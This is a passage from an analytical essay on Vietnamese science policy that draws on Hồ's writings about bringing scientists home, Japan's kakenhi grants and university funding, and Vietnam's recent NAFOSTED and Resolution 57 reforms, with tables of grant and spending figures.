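- Nguyen Viet Cuong left for JAIST in 2008, worked for a Tokyo computing company, and returned to Hanoi in 2019 to build its research centre. He also teaches graduate courses.
- Nguyen Ha Thanh held research posts in Japan before becoming an assistant professor of AI at a private university in Hanoi, as VinUni's *Nguyen Ha Thanh, PhD* records.
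- Vu Sinh Tien stayed at JAIST and joined its research faculty in 2025, according to JAIST's *VU, Sinh Tien Research Assistant Professor*.

Some people moved more than once. Nguyen Ngoc Binh, one of the first six, was rector of the University of Engineering and Technology from 2009 to 2014 and later took posts in Japan, according to AVITECH's *Prof. Nguyen Ngoc Binh*.

These examples come from public web pages, so they cannot show what share of graduates return, but they show that a graduate who stays abroad for a decade may still come back, and that one who returns may leave again. JAIST also kept some of the talent it trained or attracted. Vietnamese make up 11 of its 43 foreign faculty, the largest group in JAIST's *Number of International Researchers/Faculty Members*. Under one scholarship scheme that JAIST presented at VNU-HUS, the Hanoi University of Science, Japanese companies paid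 for a master's degree in exchange for the graduate's work afterwards. The exchange continues in other forms, including a joint programme described in UIT's *JOINT MASTER PROGRAM* (2026), in which students from Ho Chi Minh City spend one year at JAIST with free tuition and a monthly stipend.

### Who returns now

Government policy has moved closer to Hồ's plan. In December 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, passed Resolution 57, which made attracting talent part of a national push in science and technology. Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City wants to recruit 350 outstanding scientists from Vietnam and abroad by 2030, according to Việt Nam News' *Human capital* (2026).

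The same university has a visiting professor programme for people who keep their jobs elsewhere. VietNamNet reported that its first 16 members included Pham Hy Hieu, then an AI researcher at the American company xAI. He said the arrangement was attractive because visitors did not have to win grants or teach full time. But visits can be very short. According to UIT's *WELCOME PROFESSOR KIYOFUMI TANAKA* (2025), a JAIST dean came for one week in 2025, whereas China's part-time scholars had to stay at least two months a year. A week is long enough to give lectures and plan joint work, but too short for the daily contact between teachers and students that Hồ considered essential.

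Nguyen Duc Khuong, who chairs AVSE Global, thinks the question should be how people can contribute, not whether they return. In *Vietnamese talent abroad will return if they can contribute to major causes* (Luu, 2025), he says that an AVSE survey of Vietnamese talent in 31 countries found no link between income and the intention to return. The most common attraction, named by 40.2%, was an interesting problem. Respondents may understate how much money matters, and may be unusually attached to Vietnam. The finding is compatible with Hồ's demand for a living wage, since people who do not want high pay still need enough to avoid a second job.

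Nguyen also described obstacles that pay would not remove. Local projects can change when leaders change, and a professor at a leading foreign university may not qualify for the same title in Vietnam because of its rules on teaching hours.

The mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu said in VietNamNet's *Attracting talent with salary will be unsuccessful* that people with new doctorates would return for modest salaries more readily than older scientists with families. That makes Hồ's third group easier to recruit than his second, though he placed more hope in the second. One younger recruit, Nguyen Phi Le, joined Hanoi University of Science and Technology in 2010 after a master's degree in Tokyo, went back to Japan for her doctorate, and now directs an AI institute at the university, according to AI4LIFE's *PHI LE NGUYEN*.

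In VietNamNet's *Vietnam considers talent brokerage service to attract professors*, Phùng Xuân Nhạ, then education minister, pointed out that scientists abroad would not come back without able colleagues. The first few recruits are therefore the hardest to attract, which is a good argument for hiring groups rather than individuals, as Hồ proposed.

Many talented people still leave. Of 220 students who won medals at regional and international olympiads between 2016 and 2024, 146 went abroad to study, and the education ministry said most of them stayed there to work. The ministry blamed a lack of further training, poor recruitment and working conditions, and a lack of networks to involve them in research at home. Many of the later medallists would still have been students when the ministry presented these figures in November 2025, so it is too early to say where they will settle. In The Vietnamese's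 *Brain Drain or Loss of Faith?*, Lê Ngọc Hà argues that incentives cannot make up for a system that hands out research topics and positions as favours. Hồ described the same problem 16 years earlier in his story of the one-day selection.

In December 2026 the government and the company Vingroup announced grants of up to $1.5 million over three years for outstanding young Vietnamese scientists anywhere in the world, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam offers up to $1.5 million to attract top young scientists* (2026). The money is for building research teams in Vietnam, which is very close to what Hồ recommended in 2009. Three years is long enough to start a team, but the scientists he described declined as researchers over many years, so the lasting effect of the grants will depend largely on the posts and funding available to these teams afterwards.

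## What he takes from Japan on funding and the role of companies

Hồ's ideas about funding research come mostly from Japan, where he worked on grant-funded projects for many years. His 2008 article about science in general, *Tổ chức và quản lý đề tài nghiên cứu khoa học* ("Organising and managing research projects"), mainly describes kakenhi, Japan's grants-in-aid for scientific research. Researchers compete for these grants with projects they propose themselves, and the grants made up most of Japan's public money for basic science.

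### How a kakenhi proposal succeeds

Applicants choose their own question. Hồ thought the researchers in a field knew best what needed doing there. They submit proposals in October, and universities usually collect these about two weeks before the deadline so that specialist staff can check that they follow the rules, including the set length for each part. In the ordinary grant classes, applicants have exactly one page to describe the work's purpose, expected results and significance, and the state of research in Japan and abroad. Hồ liked this limit because it makes people think hard about what to include.

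The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), which runs much of the scheme, had about 4,700 reviewers. Three to six of them assess each proposal independently. Nearly half pass this stage, and panels of up to twenty reviewers then meet and choose nearly half of those. Applicants for the largest grants must also present their plans in person and answer questions within a fixed time. Results come out at the end of April, and the money arrives in June.

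Kakenhi reviewers look for clear aims, a feasible method and good recent results. Each team member lists their papers for each of the past five years, their earlier grants and how those projects were rated. Hồ considered the five-year record decisive, since kakenhi generally pays for work already under way. People whose best research is long past can still apply for an exploratory grant.

Reporting is simple by comparison. Small and medium projects submit a list of papers and patents each year and a final summary. Hồ reasoned that reviewers for international journals and leading conferences judge results better than almost anyone else. Large projects face a review after two years, and the funder can then raise, cut or stop their money.

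| Grant class, 2005 | Length and size of project | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 years, $500,000 to $1 million | 455 | 74 | 16.3% |
| A | 2–4 years, $200,000 to $500,000 | 2,515 | 525 | 20.9% |
| B | 2–4 years, $50,000 to $200,000 | 12,098 | 2,654 | 21.9% |
| C | 2–4 years, under $50,000 | 30,168 | 6,410 | 21.2% |
| Exploratory | Up to 3 years, under $50,000 | 16,119 | 1,801 | 11.2% |
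| Young scientists (A) | 2–3 years | 1,245 | 324 | 26.0% |
| Young scientists (B) | 2–3 years | 17,320 | 5,078 | 29.3% |
| Encouragement grants | 1 year | 2,809 | 861 | 30.7% |
| All | | 82,729 | 17,728 | 21.4% |

(For young scientists (B), the online copy of the article has a success rate of 19.3% and the version in a social science journal has 33.3%. The counts give 29.3%.)

The average grant was about $27,000. This probably covers one year, because the averages for classes S and A are below the minimum for a whole project. Most grants were small, and three in ten went to young scientists. Without such classes, rules that reward a strong recent record would shut out newcomers. Vietnam would have needed such classes even more, since few of its researchers had a recent international record.

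### What Vietnam did differently

Hồ wrote that officials in Vietnam often chose the questions scientists worked on, like a teacher setting an exam. He made the same complaint about the electric operating table in 2009.

The other big difference was how people used the money. In Japan nobody could treat a grant as extra income. It paid for equipment, conferences, collaboration and help for students, and the university's finance office made the payments, so researchers never handled cash. The host institution took about 15% for buildings, utilities and administration. Vietnamese grants always included a payment to the researchers themselves. Hồ did not propose abolishing this payment, but suggested that the people who managed projects also get an official share, to make their work more efficient and open. The journal version leaves out his statement that Japanese grants are never extra income.

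Eight years later, in *Đổi mới để khoa học và công nghệ là then chốt* ("Reform to make science and technology the key"), he described a worse practice. He wrote that in many places researchers had to hand back around 30% of a grant to the office that approved it. He offered no evidence beyond saying that almost everyone knew about it. If he was right, an official fee for managers would help only by replacing the hidden one. Banning payments to researchers would also fail, or drive them to second jobs, unless their salaries covered the cost of living.

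To show how hard Japanese groups worked for their money, Hồ described an information technology project he joined from 2001 to 2004. Its roughly 30 members produced 112 papers in international journals and 551 at refereed international conferences. That is almost one journal paper per member per year, while Vietnamese professors averaged about half an international journal paper in a decade. The two figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers had picked the Japanese team in a competition, while the Vietnamese average includes professors in every field and many who did no research. The Japanese members probably also had students and assistants who wrote many of the papers. A fairer comparison would be with Vietnam's best-funded computing groups.

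### Money for a few universities

Kakenhi teams often have members at several institutions. The Centers of Excellence programme, which began in 2002, instead gave groups within a single university $100,000 to $5 million a year for five years. The government wanted to make universities compete and to lift some of them into the world's top group. Hồ calculated that 12 of Japan's 744 universities won 149 of the 251 centres approved in 2002–04, or 59%. Ten of the 12 were long-established leaders and two were newer graduate institutes, one of them his employer, JAIST. In 2007 the same 12 won 44 of the 63 centres in a successor programme that funded fewer centres more generously.

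His total for 2002–04 is too low by 23 centres. JSPS counts 274, and the missing 23 are engineering centres listed for 2003 in the education ministry's (MEXT's) table of awards, *＜21世紀COEプログラム＞平成１６年度補助金交付決定状況一覧*. His 149 seems to include engineering, because Obunsha (2004), an educational publisher, lists 146 centres at the ten older universities alone. The correct share is therefore about 54%, which is still a high concentration.

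In 2016 Hồ recommended that Vietnam also invest in a few leading universities and strong groups. The Japanese figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they show where the money went but not what it achieved. The winners were mostly already strong universities. Japan also gave out thousands of small kakenhi grants every year, so researchers elsewhere had another source of money. If Vietnam copied only the centres, its system would be much narrower than Japan's.

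### How much basic research?

Hồ also wanted Vietnam to think about its mix of basic research, applied research and development research, which turns knowledge into products. In his figures for Japan in 2005, universities and companies spent their research money differently.

| Share of research spending | Basic | Applied | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 55.1% | 35.8% | 9.1% |
| Non-profit institutes | 20.3% | 35.8% | 43.9% |
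| Public research institutes | 24.4% | 29.6% | 46.0% |
| Companies | 6.3% | 19.6% | 74.1% |
| All | 14.3% | 22.8% | 62.9% |

Japan spent about 14% of its research money on basic research, and its government paid for only 19% of all research, compared with 30–38% in the United States, Germany, France and Britain. Hồ noted that Japanese companies often bought American or German patents and developed products from them, which was less risky than starting from scratch. He urged Vietnam to do the same and not to spread its money thinly over every kind of research. He also quoted advice from the World Bank and UNESCO that not every country needs basic research in many fields.

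The 14% that went to basic research is a share of all research spending in Japan, most of which came from companies. His dollar totals are ten times too small. He gives Japan's research spending as $17.1 billion, but the yen figure beside it comes to about $170 billion at his own exchange rate. The $17.1 billion is also less than the $32 billion he gives for the government's science budget alone in 2008. On the corrected total, Japan spent about $24 billion a year on basic research, equal to three-quarters of that government budget.

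The same error affects his estimate that rich countries spent about $25,000 a year per researcher. The actual figures range from about $208,000 in Japan to $262,000 in Germany. His point that the five countries spent roughly similar amounts still holds, but a Vietnamese official who relied on the article would have badly underestimated the cost of matching them.

For Vietnam, where companies did very little research, 14% would be a poor target for public spending. The table's row for universities is a better guide to their work. Universities in Japan put more than half of their spending into basic research. Hồ never proposed a percentage for Vietnam. In his slides *Bàn về các loại hình nghiên cứu khoa học và công nghệ* ("On the types of scientific and technological research"), from August 2008 or later, he filled most of the Vietnamese version of the table with question marks and put "~0"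 for basic research by companies.

In those slides, Hồ also explains why the distinction matters for judging research. He would judge basic research by the quality of its publications, applied research by publications and practical use, and development by progress and the value of the product. A single project could need all three tests. One of his examples is a state project on processing the Vietnamese language, which is AI work although he doesn't label it that way. Modeling Vietnamese grammar was basic research, adapting statistical translation to Vietnamese was applied research, and building an English–Vietnamese translation system was development.

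He also wanted everyone employed at a university or research institute to receive some basic funding and be required to produce results. This would make a system like kakenhi, which rejects almost four in five applications, less harsh. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with his complaint, in the same slides, that Vietnam handed out research money like poverty relief, unless the basic amounts were small.

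### The missing companies

Hồ's case for company research is strongest in his own field. In 2005, companies accounted for 91% of Japan's spending on information technology research and universities for only 5%. In the life sciences, companies accounted for just over half.

By 2016 Hồ thought the absence of companies from Vietnamese science was a basic weakness. He cited a survey in which 1,090 companies that invested in science and technology spent 5,439 billion dong on it in 2012, about the cost of ten kilometres of new expressway. In another survey, of 8,010 companies, more than 90% neither improved their technology nor did any research. He called the result "academic" science, and doubted that it would become central to the country's development even if the number of international papers rose several dozenfold.

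By 2025 the number was about thirteen times its 2009–11 average of 1,162 a year. So Hồ, who had earlier pressed for international publication, was by then warning that such publication would not be enough.

His explanation was that companies had little reason to innovate. Large state companies won national contracts easily and did not need to compete abroad, while smaller companies could not compete fairly with them at home. Some companies wanted Vietnamese technology because imports were expensive and left them dependent on foreign suppliers, but universities' results were not good enough to use.

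Hồ thought the state should give priority to projects in which companies help choose the problem, share the cost and work with universities. He wrote that in Germany and Japan, company representatives help plan, carry out, use and evaluate applied research. Universities could also help companies choose imported technology and learn to use it well. These proposals would improve the supply of useful research but do little about the lack of demand. He blamed that on protected markets, and a state company that wins contracts without better technology still has no strong reason to pay for it.

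### Can the state set the questions?

In the same paper Hồ called for national councils to identify urgent problems and make a single scientist responsible for solving each one. He wrote that Vietnam had done this before, when it put Professor Đặng Văn Ngữ in charge of a ten-year campaign against malaria in the North. He suggested new missions on problems such as salt water in the Mekong Delta and which reservoirs to empty during floods. He also admired China, where members of the Politburo regularly attended lectures by scientists and where, in 2012, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had started a five-year big data programme worth nearly $200 million.

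Hồ also praised letting researchers choose their own questions, and Japan funded both approaches with separate money. The five national missions he listed for 2008, including a supercomputer and space rockets, had a combined budget of about 131 billion yen, while kakenhi had 193 billion. The two approaches are compatible if officials name the problem and leave the method to scientists. For big programmes he recommended the Japan Science and Technology Agency's (JST) procedure, which is close to the open competition he had proposed in 2009.

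The harder problem is deciding whom to trust, because Hồ's plan gives the chosen scientist full authority in a system where he said officials traded grants for favours. Open records would help only if someone could act on them. He also warned that Vietnamese institutions were quick to propose large projects on topics in the news, and that these produced few results anyone used. His remedy was to make leaders stake their honour on a solution that works, though that could discourage them from taking on the most difficult problems.

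He wanted Vietnam to support a narrower range of basic research than kakenhi does, concentrating on knowledge that the country's development needs and that nobody else is producing. This criterion makes sense for the ecology of the Mekong Delta but is less helpful in mathematics or machine learning, where researchers often cannot tell in advance which results will be useful.

### Japan since 2008

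Japan's later record is less encouraging than Hồ's account of its rise. In April 2025, an innovation subcommittee advising Japan's industry ministry described the country's scientific strength as relatively sluggish even within Asia, and listed slowness in attracting talent from abroad among its problems. Good selection rules were evidently not enough to keep Japan ahead, though this doesn't show that kakenhi chooses projects badly, since many other things affect a country's research. The subcommittee's proposals include concentrated support for universities that can compete internationally, so Japan has not abandoned that part of the model.

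Hồ continued to present Japan as a country to learn from. After leaving JAIST in 2018, he wrote an undated preface to VANJ's *Tuyển tập Khoa học và Công nghệ Nhật Bản*, a collection of articles mostly by Vietnamese who had studied and worked in Japan. In it, he credits Japan's rise to sound policy, determination and tireless creativity, but does not discuss the slowdown. His praise may still be fair because the preface is about a century of progress, but a reader looking for current lessons would also need the recent history.

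### Vietnam's funding today

Vietnam's nearest equivalent to kakenhi is NAFOSTED, the state research fund. In 2016 Hồ credited it with a clear improvement in basic research, but thought many of its projects did not address scientifically important questions. He was harsher about the state's key programmes for applied research, which looked to him like collections of unrelated projects. In the version he published in Vietnam National University, Hanoi's journal (2016), he said these programmes seemed to be improving, and asked that their results be judged mainly by practical use.

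NAFOSTED also funds applied research under 2016 rules that the science ministry amended in 2024 (NAFOSTED, 2025). The government reorganised the fund in June 2026 through *Nghị định Quy định về tổ chức và hoạt động của Quỹ* (2026), a decree that requires independent expert review and open competition. Applicants receive a summary of the reviewers' comments but not the reviewers' names. The state gives the fund its annual budget as a lump sum before the list of projects is fixed, which leaves more room for questions that researchers choose. In *National sci-tech foundation operates according to international standards*, Bạch (2026) reports that making NAFOSTED independent, transparent and competitive is now an explicit goal for the first time. Its independence is still limited, because it remains part of the science ministry and the minister appoints its director, advisory council and supervisory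 board.

The decree also lets NAFOSTED share costs with companies and pay for some projects only after they deliver. The company or institution then spends its own money first and gets nothing from the fund if the project fails, unless the contract provides otherwise. The government reserves this method for projects with clearly defined products, which fits Hồ's view that development research needs its own tests. But few universities could afford to take part without a company's financial support.

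A new programme for basic research in the natural sciences combines the two ways of choosing questions. According to Nhan Dan's *Prioritising funding for basic research linked to strategic technologies*, NAFOSTED will support research directions for nine or ten years and aims to establish about 30 strong groups by 2030 and 50 by 2035. Groups will compete for funding, with priority for work connected to technologies the state considers strategic. This is close to what Hồ asked for in 2016. The long funding period should help researchers attempt harder problems, though a target of doubling the share of papers in leading journals by 2035 could lead them back to safe ones.

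The state now expects companies to pay for most research. The People's Army Newspaper article *Resolution No. 57 unleashes innovation potential for enterprises, education establishments* describes a target of spending 2% of GDP on science and technology, with 60% of it from companies. Companies would then be spending 1.2% of GDP, a very large change if most of them still resemble the ones Hồ described in 2016.

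In May 2025, Hanoi University of Science and Technology and Japan's development agency, JICA, presented a joint AI research programme (Anhtn, 2025, *AI talents gain more opportunities to break through in Vietnam*). Japanese companies bring business problems, help select students to work on them for six to twelve months, and can then hire those students. JST and Vietnam's science ministry have also funded joint research. Their *Japan – Vietnam Joint Call for Proposals* (2024) offered up to 105 million yen for the Japanese side of each project.

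The Hanoi programme follows Hồ's advice to involve companies from the start, and gives students the industrial experience he thought most Vietnamese researchers lacked. But the companies choosing the problems and hiring the graduates are Japanese. Vietnamese companies will benefit only if they later hire some of those graduates or start bringing their own problems and money to the programme.
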